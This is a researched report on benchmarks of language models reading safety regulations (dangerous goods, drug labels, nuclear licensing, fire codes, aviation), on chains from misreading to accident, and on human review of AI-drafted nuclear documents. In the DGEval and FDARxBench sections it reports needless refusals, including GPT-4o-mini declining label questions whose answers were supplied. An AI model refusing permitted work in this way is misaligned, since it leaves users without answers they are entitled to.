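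The low scores for naming the section matter because a careful user wants to check an answer against the Code. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro usually named the wrong section. The published results don't show whether the wrong sections exist, so readers can't tell whether a model cited the wrong real section or made one up. More reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice score from 57.9 to 75.5 percent, but its score for naming sections fell from 10.6 to 7.5 percent.

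Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, marked the open answers, and another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias, but argue that experts agreed with the marker closely enough to limit the concern. The two experts who reviewed 100 of its judgments accepted only 74 and 71 percent of them. Those judgments also rated qualities such as clarity and completeness, while the benchmark marks answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first in the other three parts, so its lead does not depend on the marker, but the exact scores on open questions do.

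### Where the models were weakest

The easiest multiple-choice topics, two on classification and one on documents, had averages of 82 to 85 percent across all configurations. Stowage and segregation on board averaged about 50 percent. Over 90 percent of the questions have four options, so guessing alone earns about 25 percent. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

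score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this simple estimate, a model that scores 50 percent can answer 33 percent of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 82 to 85 percent can answer 76 to 80 percent. This gap is wider than the gap in scores. The averages include some very weak models, so they show which topics are hard, but not how well the best model does on them.

The list lookups vary even more.

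| Field | What it tells the user | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marine pollutant | Whether the substance harms sea life | 80.5% |
| Primary hazard class | The main kind of danger | 74.3% |
| Packing group | The degree of danger | 71.0% |
| Shipping name | The official name for transport | 44.9% |
| Stowage code | Extra conditions on where it travels | 39.8% |
| Stowage category | On deck, below deck or both | 36.1% |
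| Segregation code | What to keep it away from | 25.5% |
| Special provisions | Additional requirements and exceptions | 21.3% |
| Segregation group | Which group it belongs to under the segregation rules | 18.4% |

Scores differ between fields partly because the answers take different forms. Whether a substance is a marine pollutant is a yes-or-no question, and even Llama 3.2 3B, which scored zero on 12 of the 16 fields, got 61.1 percent on it. A stowage entry may contain several codes, and a model has to produce all of them for full marks.

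Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on pollutants and hazard classes, 79.2 percent on segregation groups and 51.5 percent on stowage codes. The last two scores are less certain. The researchers used the weights to draw the sample, so only about 12 of the 485 questions would have covered stowage codes and about six would have covered segregation groups. A score near 50 percent on 12 questions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

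The results by job role show the same weakness. At its highest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.4 percent on questions for consignors and 82.3 percent on questions for packers, but 70.8 percent for ship loaders and 73.5 percent for ship operators. It would pass the test overall but fail for the two ship roles. The difference was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98.8 percent for packers and 94.8 percent for ship loaders.

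The high scores for packers may be falsely reassuring, because a model could do very well on the packers' questions without knowing the rules on segregation inside a container. The course on those rules counts towards the scores for ship loaders and operators but not for packers, although Thomas and colleagues explain that packing is when someone decides which goods share a container.

### The effect of web search

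Most consumer chatbots can search the web, so the researchers repeated two parts of the test with search switched on. They used three small commercial models at their lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Lookup, no search | Lookup, search | Multiple choice, no search | Multiple choice, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% | 87.8% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
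| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 69.3% | 57.9% | 51.0% |

Search raised lookup scores by an average of 25 points but barely changed the multiple-choice average, although one model gained about 6 points and another lost about 7. Thomas and colleagues suggest that search adds little when a question requires reasoning about given options. Another possible reason is that websites reproduce much of the list, while the full Code is sold in paid editions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't report stowage and segregation lookups separately.

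### What DGEval can and cannot measure

The main test is closed-book, so it cannot show how well a model would apply the Code with the text available. Thomas and colleagues agree that the multiple-choice comparison measures recall. They consider it fair because the trainees also worked from memory, but add that real practitioners would consult the Code and should be considerably more accurate. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the trainees, this does not show that it would outperform a shipper who can consult the Code.

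Each configuration ran only once, so the scores don't show how much results vary between runs, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Gemini 3.1 Pro's multiple-choice scores at its three settings range from 94.0 to 95.8 percent, and the difference may be due to chance.

Thomas and colleagues say they kept the questions and answers private so that developers could not train models on the answers, and they plan a server that will score submitted answers under a licence agreement. But this means outsiders cannot check the answer key. In-house experts reviewed only 22 of the 9,443 possible lookup questions, though the answers came from the company's own list, which is presumably more reliable than answers written by a model.

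Six of the seven researchers work for NCB Hazcheck, which sells training and software for checking dangerous-goods shipments. The paper recommends that trained people verify models' answers against the Code or a certified compliance system, which would benefit the company. It discloses the affiliations but does not discuss them as a limitation. The commercial interest doesn't explain all the findings, though, because the most prominent result, that two models beat people who had just taken the company's courses, doesn't help sell those courses.

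Models also refused a few questions on safety grounds and scored zero for them. The two Claude models declined four, on subjects such as pathogens and inhalation toxicity, and GPT-5.5 declined one on nitroglycerin. A refusal is inconvenient for a shipper, but it is safer than a wrong stowage code.

### The same questions with and without the text

The clearest comparison between closed-book and open-book testing comes from medicines. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has 17,223 questions about 700 US drug labels, the official documents on a medicine's use and risks. Reviewers from the Food and Drug Administration helped decide which kinds of question matter. Ten models answered with no text, with the whole label, and with only the passages that contain the answer.

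| Models and questions | No text | Whole label | Right passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, one section needed | 22.1% | 52.6% | 79.4% |
| Average of ten models, two sections needed | 33.8% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.1, one section needed | 34.3% | 54.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.1, two sections needed | 51.5% | 46.1% | 80.5% |

These models do much better with the right passage than a closed-book score would suggest. Giving them the whole label helped far less, even though an average label has only about 7,700 tokens. When a question required two sections, GPT-5.1 did worse with the label than without it.

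Needless refusals may explain part of the gap. When given the whole label, GPT-4o-mini declined to answer 33 percent of the two-section questions, although the label contained the answer. The marking may also exaggerate the gap. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers come from short passages, so a model that uses the rest of the label to give a fuller answer can lose marks. A language model marked the answers, and in a small check its marks matched the human consensus on 15 of 19 one-section answers and 11 of 15 two-section answers.

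The test also includes 3,935 questions about things the label does not mention, which a model should decline to answer. Claude Opus answered 22.6 percent of them, compared with 1.8 percent for Llama-70B. But Claude Opus was less likely to refuse questions it should have answered, so a buyer who looks at only one of these rates could choose the wrong model for the job.

In an open-book test on nuclear licensing documents, accuracy depended heavily on how the system searched them. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 200 questions about two chapters (about 500 pages) of the safety report for a NuScale reactor. GPT-4.1 wrote all the answers, but accuracy ranged from 43.5 to 81.5 percent across search methods. With the best method, the model chose what to read next based on the evidence it had already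 collected.

The best system scored lowest, 72.9 percent, on factual questions and highest, 92.3 percent, on judging whether the design meets a requirement. This order is misleading because a safety report describes a design that is meant to comply, so the correct answer to 98 percent of the judgment questions is "yes". A program that always answered "yes" would score higher on these questions than the best system did. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the questions do little to separate good systems from bad ones.

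They also classify 29 of the 38 wrong answers from one version as mostly differences in wording, and conclude that only 4.5 percent of all answers had errors that matter in practice. But these 29 are the answers that two automatic scores rated as well supported by the text. A model can find the right passage, stay close to it and still draw the wrong conclusion, as happens in many misreadings. Someone would have to read all 29 answers to justify the 4.5 percent figure.

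### Fire codes and aviation rules

A test on Hong Kong's fire code shows how much easier it is for models to choose an answer than to write one. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions without giving them the code. One open question describes a restaurant with about 80 customers and a main exit door that opens inwards. This breaks the code, which requires exits for more than 30 people to open in the direction of escape. A model answering from memory has to know both the threshold and the required direction.

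Grok-4 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 90 percent, possibly helped by live web search. Architects and fire engineers rated five models' answers to the open questions for accuracy, giving 100 to a fully accurate answer, 60 to one that omitted critical information, 30 to one that contained fabricated content and 0 to one that fundamentally misunderstood the rule. The models' average scores ranged from 57.4 to 65.9. Most answers had major problems, though Qiu and colleagues do not report how many had each kind. The raters scored every model higher for clarity than for accuracy.

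The researchers left 32 of the 100 open questions out of the human ratings because the experts disagreed so much about them. This makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it may exclude questions about the provisions that are hardest to interpret.

The multiple-choice score fell for 12 of the 14 configurations when the prompt did not mention Hong Kong. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 86 to about 81 percent. A model that has learned many countries' fire codes can easily recall a rule from the wrong country, as in the "competent person" example from the construction rule.

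A larger comparison, *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport operations and aviation rules, again without the source text. GPT-5.5 did best with 82.7 percent, followed by GPT-5 with 80.3 percent. Visitors to an aviation conference scored about 95 percent in an informal quiz, but the sample was small and self-selected.

US regulations seemed to be by far the hardest subject. Models got an average of 53 percent of those questions wrong, compared with about 23 percent for both international rules and ground operations. When Brooker and Hughes examined the questions that every model failed, they found that two answers in their own answer key were wrong and several others doubtful. Four more questions depended on figures that the models never received. The true error rate for US rules is therefore probably lower than 53 percent.

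One of the remaining errors concerns safety cones around a parked aircraft. Nearly all the models followed common airport practice and chose a cone at each wingtip, but the manual behind the question requires only the cone under the tail.

### Patterns across the tests

The scores in the next table come from different questions and marking methods, so they do not rank the fields by difficulty.

| Test | Text supplied | Best result | Weakest area |
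|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods (Thomas and colleagues) | No, except in the search trial | 95.8% on multiple choice | Naming the section, then stowage and segregation |
| Medicines (Xiong and colleagues) | None, whole label or right passages | 56.2% on one-section questions with the whole label | Questions that need two sections |
| Nuclear licensing (Jeon and colleagues) | Yes, through search | 81.5% | Factual questions |
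| Fire code (Qiu and colleagues) | No | 90% on multiple choice | Open questions |
| Aviation (Brooker and Hughes) | No | 82.7% | US regulations, partly because of faulty answers |

Access to the right text often matters more than the choice of model. With web search, GPT-5.4 Mini did nearly as well on dangerous-goods lookups as GPT-5.5 did without it, and better search nearly doubled GPT-4.1's score on the nuclear report. Models tend to score higher on multiple-choice questions than on open questions, which are closer to what people ask at work. They also do better on widely published facts, such as a substance's hazard class, than on the local or operational details that determine what someone has to do.

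None of the five tests reports how often a model leaves out a requirement that applies, which may be the error users care about most. For *An NLP-based System for Automated Compliance Analysis and Requirement Classification*, Ding and Lindén (2025) interviewed staff at the engine maker Volvo Penta about a system that sorts clauses from safety standards by relevance. They identified missed requirements as a critical barrier to adopting the system.

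GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after these runs, and neither seems to have a published result on any of the five tests. Both may well do better than the models in the table. DGEval will need a new answer key, because the next amendment to the IMDG Code takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shippers will be able to follow either edition for a year.

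## How a misreading can lead to an accident

A language model's wrong answer about a safety regulation becomes dangerous when someone writes it into a procedure, design or permit, someone else acts on that document, and nothing stops the resulting hazard. Each step has its own safeguards, so most wrong answers probably never lead to an injury.

### From the text to the harm

The table follows two errors from the rule to the accident. The last column lists what has to fail for each step to happen.

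| Step | Incompatible cargo | Pressure limit too high | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | The model overlooks a code that keeps two substances apart | The model turns 70 MPa into 75 MPa | The model's reading of the text |
| Wrong answer | "They may share a container" | "The tank may run at 75 MPa" | Any automatic check of the answer |
| Document | A packing plan lists both substances | An operating procedure gives 75 MPa | The user and whoever approves the document |
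| Action | A packer loads both | An operator fills the tank to 75 MPa | The worker's own knowledge, and any software or alarm that could block the step |
| Hazard | The packages leak and the contents mix | The vessel bears more stress than its designers intended | The packaging, or the relief valve |
| Harm | Poisonous gas reaches the crew | The vessel bursts, or a leak ignites | Spare strength, gas detectors, ventilation, distance and rescue |

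In the cargo example, suppose a shipper wants to send a cyanide salt and an acid, which release poisonous hydrogen cyanide gas if they mix. Suppose their hazard classes don't require separating them, but a segregation code elsewhere in the dangerous-goods list does. A model that considers only the classes will answer that the two substances can share a container. This error is realistic because segregation codes were among the fields on which models did worst in the test by Thomas and colleagues.

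The packer works from the plan and may have no reason to look up the code. Because the misreading does not itself make a package leak, most containers packed this way would arrive safely. The shipper might take each safe arrival as evidence that the plan is sound and use it again, so the number of dangerous containers could grow for years before one leaks.

Suppose the tank in the hydrogen store would burst at 140 MPa. That is twice 70 MPa and still about 1.87 times 75 MPa, so a new tank would almost certainly survive at the higher pressure. An old tank is a greater worry because its spare strength is partly there to cover corrosion and wear from repeated filling, and the wrong limit uses up some of that strength.

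The tank should also have a relief valve, which releases gas before the pressure gets too high. If the installer set the valve from the manufacturer's data plate, it opens before the tank reaches 75 MPa and the error has no further effect. The valve opens too late if the installer used the model's answer instead, and an alarm with the same setting does not sound.

Safety margins help only with quantities. A tank at 7 percent over its limit is still fairly safe, but a rule that two substances must travel apart, or that an attendant must stand outside a confined space, has no such margin. A model that omits an exception or condition can therefore remove a whole safeguard, while a small numerical error often only weakens one.

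### ValuJet Flight 592

On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after taking off from Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The accident involved no language model, but it shows how an error in handling hazardous goods can pass through several organisations. *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, attributes the crash to a fire in the cargo compartment that began when one or more chemical oxygen generators went off.

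These generators are canisters that make oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had given them to ValuJet to carry as cargo. They were "unexpended", meaning they could still react. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* explains that the reaction produced both heat and oxygen, and that tyres in the cargo provided the fuel. The shipment therefore also put incompatible goods together.

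Before the flight, the generators had no safety caps or hazardous-materials labels, and someone had attached the wrong kind of parts tag. A summary in AVweb's *Close-Up*, possibly machine-written, adds that a stock clerk labelled them "empty". If the clerk did, the label hid the most important fact about the cargo, because an empty generator is scrap but an unexpended one can start a fire. A language model drafting a shipping description could make the same mistake by dropping the "un" from "unexpended".

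The NTSB examined whether Work Card 0069, a maintenance instruction, gave workers adequate information about the generators, but it did not list the card's wording among its three probable causes. Those were that SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, that ValuJet failed to oversee its contractors, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in such compartments. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that a misread document brought down the aircraft.

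The contributing factors also mostly concern supervision and training. The FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's maintenance or responded to earlier generator fires. ValuJet had not made sure that its own staff and its contractors' staff knew the airline did not carry hazardous materials. A clearer work card might have prompted someone to fit the caps, but the shipping staff would still have lacked training and the hold would still have had no smoke detector.

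In its recommendation letter, the NTSB concluded that if the fire started before take-off, the crew most likely would not have taken off had a detector warned them. If the fire started later, a warning would have given them more time to land. Without a suppression system, which the rules did not require, the crew could not put the fire out.

### Independent checks and shared errors

The ValuJet crash can also support a more reassuring view of misreadings, because it took failures by a contractor, an airline and a regulator to cause it, and a single working barrier might have prevented it. Engineers normally assume that people will make mistakes, so they add margins and checks to catch them. Even fairly weak checks are effective together if they are independent.

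Suppose a model misreads a requirement in 5 percent of its answers and two later checks each miss 10 percent of errors. The chance that a misreading gets past both is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or one answer in 2,000. The physical safeguards come on top of that.

The calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same errors. A company might use one model to answer the shipper's question, draft the packing plan and compare the plan with the Code. These three judgments are not independent, because they all rely on the same training and often on the same converted text. If the conversion software dropped a line with an exception from that text, the model cannot find the exception at any step.

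Some of the tests described earlier give an idea of how persistent an error can be. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, repeated about 40 percent of its wrong answers in all ten further attempts in Wu and Xiao's test. Suppose that in 40 percent of cases both checks repeat the original error, and that otherwise they work independently as before. The chance becomes

0.05 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.02

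or about one answer in 50, which is 40 times higher. The two checks still look the same on an organisation chart.

Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its errors even more consistently in the test by Simpson and colleagues, and all nine experts in the system for Japanese statutes shared one misreading. These results make shared errors plausible, but they do not show how often a company would encounter them. The tests repeated a question or combined several answers to it, and did not follow an error from a drafting step into a checking step, where a different prompt might lead the model to read the text differently.

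People's checks are not fully independent either. Everyone who trusted an "empty" label would have made the same mistake about the oxygen generators. A human reviewer may also trust the model too much. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results.

A popular model can also cause the same error at many sites. Ten safety officers who read a rule for themselves may misread it in different ways, and some will get it right, but if they all ask the same model, they may all get the same wrong limit. Comparing procedures with another plant is normally a useful way to find mistakes, but in this case the matching limits would make the error look correct.

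Neither a relief valve left at the manufacturer's setting nor a gas detector depends on how a language model reads a regulation, but a second answer from the same model does. Whether checks use different sources of information therefore matters more than how many checks there are.

### A near miss with a ship's cargo

In a recent military incident, a chatbot's error passed through several of the steps in the table. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship, and some of CNN's sources said aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.

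The analyst behind the report had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. This did not test the conclusion, and it made the error harder to notice because military officials trust reports in this format.

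Officials examined the report more closely just before the operation and discovered the mistake. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, they stopped the operation before any action on the water. This supports the view that later checks work, but this one came very late. Lillis and Cohen also report that the government has no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output.

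The account relies on anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to its request for comment. The case is also only indirectly related to safety rules, because the chatbot got a fact about a ship wrong and no regulation was involved.

Neither this incident nor ValuJet is a confirmed case of a language model misreading a safety rule and causing harm or a near miss. It is not known whether such a case has already happened. The evidence for the full chain from misreading to accident comes from tests of the first step and comparable events for the later steps.

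An accident caused by a model's misreading could be hard to recognise. An investigator might find an incorrect limit of 75 MPa in an operating procedure without knowing where it came from. Without the conversation between the procedure's author and the model, nobody could trace the number to a misreading. A lack of confirmed accidents of this kind would therefore be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

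### Scoring errors by their consequences

If only some errors can lead to serious harm, a test should count those errors more heavily. DGEval gives extra weight only to whole topics. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) weight each piece of information in an air traffic controller's instruction to a pilot. These instructions have much in common with regulations. For example, "BAW123, after passing ALPHA, climb to flight level 250" has an addressee, a condition, an action and a number.

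Forty controllers, 30 of them from China and five each from Singapore and India, rated how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each type of information. The researchers used the average ratings to assign each type one of a few weights.

| Information | Average rating (0 to 10) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Callsign (which aircraft) | 8.78 | 1.0 |
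| Heading (direction) | 7.15 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

There are two ways to combine the weights into a score. Let w be the weight of a piece of information, and let m be 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not. The linear score is the share of the total weight that the model gets right:

linear score = Σ(w × m) / Σw

The geometric score uses logarithms, so that a serious error reduces the score much more:

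geometric score = exp[ Σ(w × log(ε + m)) / Σw ]

Here ε is 0.00001, which prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. If the model fails to identify the action at all, both scores are zero.

Suppose a model gets the callsign and the condition in the example right but gives flight level 350 instead of 250. The weights are 1 for the callsign, 0.5 for the condition and 1 for the altitude, so

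linear score = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 2.5 = 0.60

geometric score ≈ exp[ (0 + 0 + log 0.00001) / 2.5 ] = exp(−11.51 / 2.5) ≈ 0.01

A pilot who followed the instruction would climb 10,000 feet too high, possibly into the path of another aircraft. A score of 0.01 reflects this better than 0.60, which makes the instruction seem more than half right.

The geometric score contains less new information than it seems to. For a single action, it is almost exactly

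geometric score ≈ 10^(−5 × (1 − linear score))

so the two scores always rank single actions in the same order. They can disagree only when the researchers average over several actions. Two actions with linear scores of 1.0 and 0.2 have the same linear average as two that both score 0.6. Their geometric averages are about 0.50 and 0.01, so the geometric score strongly favours getting one action completely right over getting both partly right.

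The score of 0.01 also depends on ε. If ε were 0.001, the same output would score 0.06. Chang and colleagues report that changing ε across four orders of magnitude left their published scores unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, although the models' ranking could well stay the same.

Controllers' judgments give some support to the geometric score. Controllers rated how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the original instructions. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with an ordinary F1 score, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

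In another exercise, controllers chose the safer of two outputs. The geometric score matched their choice in 76 percent of comparisons, the linear score in 64 percent and F1 in 41 percent. According to the paper, the output with the higher F1 score in each pair had lost a safety-critical detail. If so, controllers judged that output safer in 41 percent of comparisons. Either the pairs did not all follow this design, or controllers disagreed with the researchers about what was critical.

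### What the scores show about models

The main test uses 500 real instructions from the United States and Europe. Five controllers annotated them. Eight models received a description of the task but no worked examples. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | F1 | Linear | Geometric | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
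| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude from the difference between F1 and the geometric score that ordinary scores overestimate how reliable models are. GPT-5.4, for example, has an F1 of 0.737 but a geometric score of 0.541. But the geometric formula lowers the score of almost any incomplete answer, which accounts for part of this difference. For six of the eight models, the linear score is higher than F1, even though it uses the controllers' weights. When the researchers gave every type of information the same weight, GPT-5.4's geometric score changed only from 0.541 to 0.530. The drop therefore comes mainly from the formula and is weak evidence that models make especially dangerous mistakes.

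The scores also make some of the errors look more serious than they are. Models often labelled "turn left heading two eight zero" as one piece of text, while the correct answer separates the turn from the number. The marking then counts the heading as missing, even though it is in the output. GPT-5.4 kept the number somewhere in the relevant part of its answer in 86 of 93 cases.

Missing conditions were a more worrying weakness. Across the eight models, 3,330 of 5,864 actions had a geometric score below 0.10, and about half of these lacked a condition. Without its condition, an instruction to climb "after passing ALPHA" becomes an instruction to climb immediately. A careless summary of the confined-space exception makes the same mistake when it keeps the permission but omits the restriction.

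For that reason, the weight of 0.5 for a condition would be too low for many safety rules. Even in aviation, the weight isn't settled. In an earlier study, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) asked five controllers in Beijing about instructions to aircraft on the ground. Conditions got a weight of 0.95 in that study, close to the maximum. If a model gets the callsign and altitude right but drops the condition, its geometric score is 0.10 with a weight of 0.5 and about 0.02 with a weight of 0.95.

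The earlier study also shows that a previous processing step can greatly reduce a model's score. On accurate transcripts of 1,000 messages from Singapore's Changi Airport, GPT-4o-mini had a consequence-weighted score of 0.45. When speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, the score fell to 0.07. Even on accurate transcripts, the best of the 11 models scored only 0.69, and no model got both the action and all its critical details right in more than about 42 percent of messages.

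A scoring system for regulations would need new weights from people who know the hazards, and would have to account for the direction of an error. Both formulas score a wrong altitude the same whether it is too high or too low. Applied to the hydrogen tank, they would give a limit of 65 MPa the same score as one of 75 MPa.

### How often models understate danger

A second test in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* does take direction into account. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions back so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. The researchers wrote 1,000 such readbacks, 300 of them correct and 700 with deliberate errors. A model had to rate each one at one of four levels: correct, high risk, critical or extreme. The understatement rate is the share of all readbacks that the model rated below the right level.

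A model cannot understate the risk of a correct readback, so including correct readbacks lowers the rate. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing by the 700 faulty readbacks instead of all 1,000.

| Model | Right level | Understated, all readbacks | Understated, faulty readbacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 45.9% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 24.0% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 15.7% | 22% |
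| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6% | 10.0% | 14% |
| Qwen-plus | 53.0% | 4.9% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 3.1% | 4% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus had almost the same geometric score in the first test, 0.338 and 0.343, but GPT-4o-mini understated danger about nine times as often. A buyer who tested only how well the models extract information would have missed this difference. When the prompt included explicit rules and examples, GPT-4o-mini's rate of understating danger fell from 45.9 to 4.9 percent.

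A model can have a low understatement rate and still judge risk poorly. Llama-3.1-8B rarely understated danger, but it chose the right level less often than any other model, mostly because it rated the risk too high. A model that rated every readback extreme would never understate the danger, but controllers would soon ignore its warnings.

The rates apply only to this test, in which 70 percent of readbacks are wrong by design, far more than on a real frequency. The researchers ran these tests in spring 2026 and left the strongest commercial models out of the readback test, so current systems may do better.

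For dropped conditions, the rates may even be too low. The answer key lists a readback without its condition as "high", the lowest of the three danger levels. Half of the 40 controllers agreed, but another 45 percent rated the error critical or extreme. A model that answers "high" therefore gets full marks, although nearly half of the controllers considered the danger greater than that.

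## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Nearly every organisation that uses a language model for safety documents relies on a person to check the output. This reviewer is one of the safeguards between a misread rule and an accident, and often the only one who compares the document with the regulation. Relying on a reviewer is especially risky in nuclear licensing, because the documents are very long and a wrong limit can stay in force for decades.

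### A licensing chapter in one day

A company that wants to run a commercial reactor in the United States has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor is safe. The NRC's review of an application from the reactor company NuScale took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026).

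In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced the results of a trial meant to speed up such work. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, took one day to turn an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft in the form the NRC expects. A team of people would typically need four to six weeks. Human writers can also broaden the scope of a statement. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls the draft a licence application, but according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), it was only chapter 5 of one.

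Gordian uses retrieval and cites the passages it draws on. One expert checked its draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. The department credits the draft with "quality, rigor, and depth". Its spokesperson was more modest in Nuclear News, saying the expert found the draft matched what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", normally a first issue that others will still correct. Neither account gives the number of errors, the hours the expert spent or the share of figures the expert compared with the sources.

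The spokesperson also acknowledged that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For example, a coolant might normally run at up to 300°C and never be allowed to exceed 350°C. A draft that gives 350°C as the top of the normal range removes the whole safety margin, yet anyone who searches the source for "350" will find it. Somebody evidently noticed the tool's weakness, which counts in favour of human review. But we can't tell from the trial what share of the errors the expert found, because nobody has established how many there were.

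The department adds that, according to a recent study, AI could shorten both drafting and regulatory review by up to 50 percent. The figure seems to come from a paper by Sinha Roy and colleagues, which describes a plan for testing a different tool, made by Microsoft, and contains no results. They present 50 percent as the reduction possible with a whole system that links design data to safety documents.

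Their plan describes a more informative test than the trial. The tool would draft the safety analysis for a test facility whose real analysis the department has already approved. Experts who had no part in writing the approved version would compare the two, and department staff would later review a draft as if an applicant had submitted it. The experts would find omissions fairly easily because they would have a complete document for comparison, which reviewers in ordinary use do not. The researchers would also use the approved version to choose the tool's sources, giving it help that would not be available for a new reactor.

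### A search assistant for plants, and the regulator's own tools

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which searches the industry's rules and records, has also been available since August 2026 to US nuclear plants that belong to the industry groups behind it. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies helped its developer, Atomic Canyon, build and validate it. Workers can ask questions in plain language, and NIVA answers from sources that include NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* adds that the industry tried it out for six months, with the operator of 21 reactors among the early users. Neither article gives an accuracy figure.

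A licensing draft goes to a reviewer, but an answer from NIVA goes straight to the person who asked, who may not have known the rule. That person also has to work out what kind of document the answer comes from. NRC guides generally describe acceptable ways of meeting a regulation, and an industry body's standard is not a regulation. Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data and argues that they handle nuclear terms better than general-purpose AI does. This training may well help NIVA find the right document, but it does not ensure that the answer includes every condition in that document.

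The NRC also uses language models. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists two systems in use, one for retrieving and generating text in licensing and oversight and one for office tasks, and two more in preparation. It also states that AI does not replace "professional judgment or legal interpretation". NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* includes work close to that boundary, such as reviewing applications to raise a reactor's power, supporting rulemaking and writing first drafts. If a summary leaves out a condition, it can affect the reviewer's decision, because the reviewer may never open the page that contains the condition.

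NRC officials say that staff check what the models produce. Nicholas Buggs, the commission's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March 2026 that "we're always validating, always looking at the outputs", according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the commission's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants technical reviewers to find information faster without any loss in the quality or independence of decisions. In June 2026, another official said that AI was already shortening reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026).

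These statements are about intentions and speed. The strategic plan lists seven areas in which the NRC will measure progress, including productivity and public confidence, but none is specifically about errors that reviewers miss. A review could be shorter because staff find the relevant passages sooner or because they read fewer of them, and measuring the time saved would not distinguish between the two.

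The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the commission is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September. The technology is the same, and the new name may not help staff stay sceptical of it.

### The objection that writing is part of the safety work

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) makes the most developed criticism, arguing that developers misunderstand what licensing is for. A company writes the documents so that the people responsible for a plant understand its hazards and can show that they control them. UK nuclear safety principles, for example, require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". If a model writes the analysis, the document can be complete even though the company's engineers have not done the thinking behind it.

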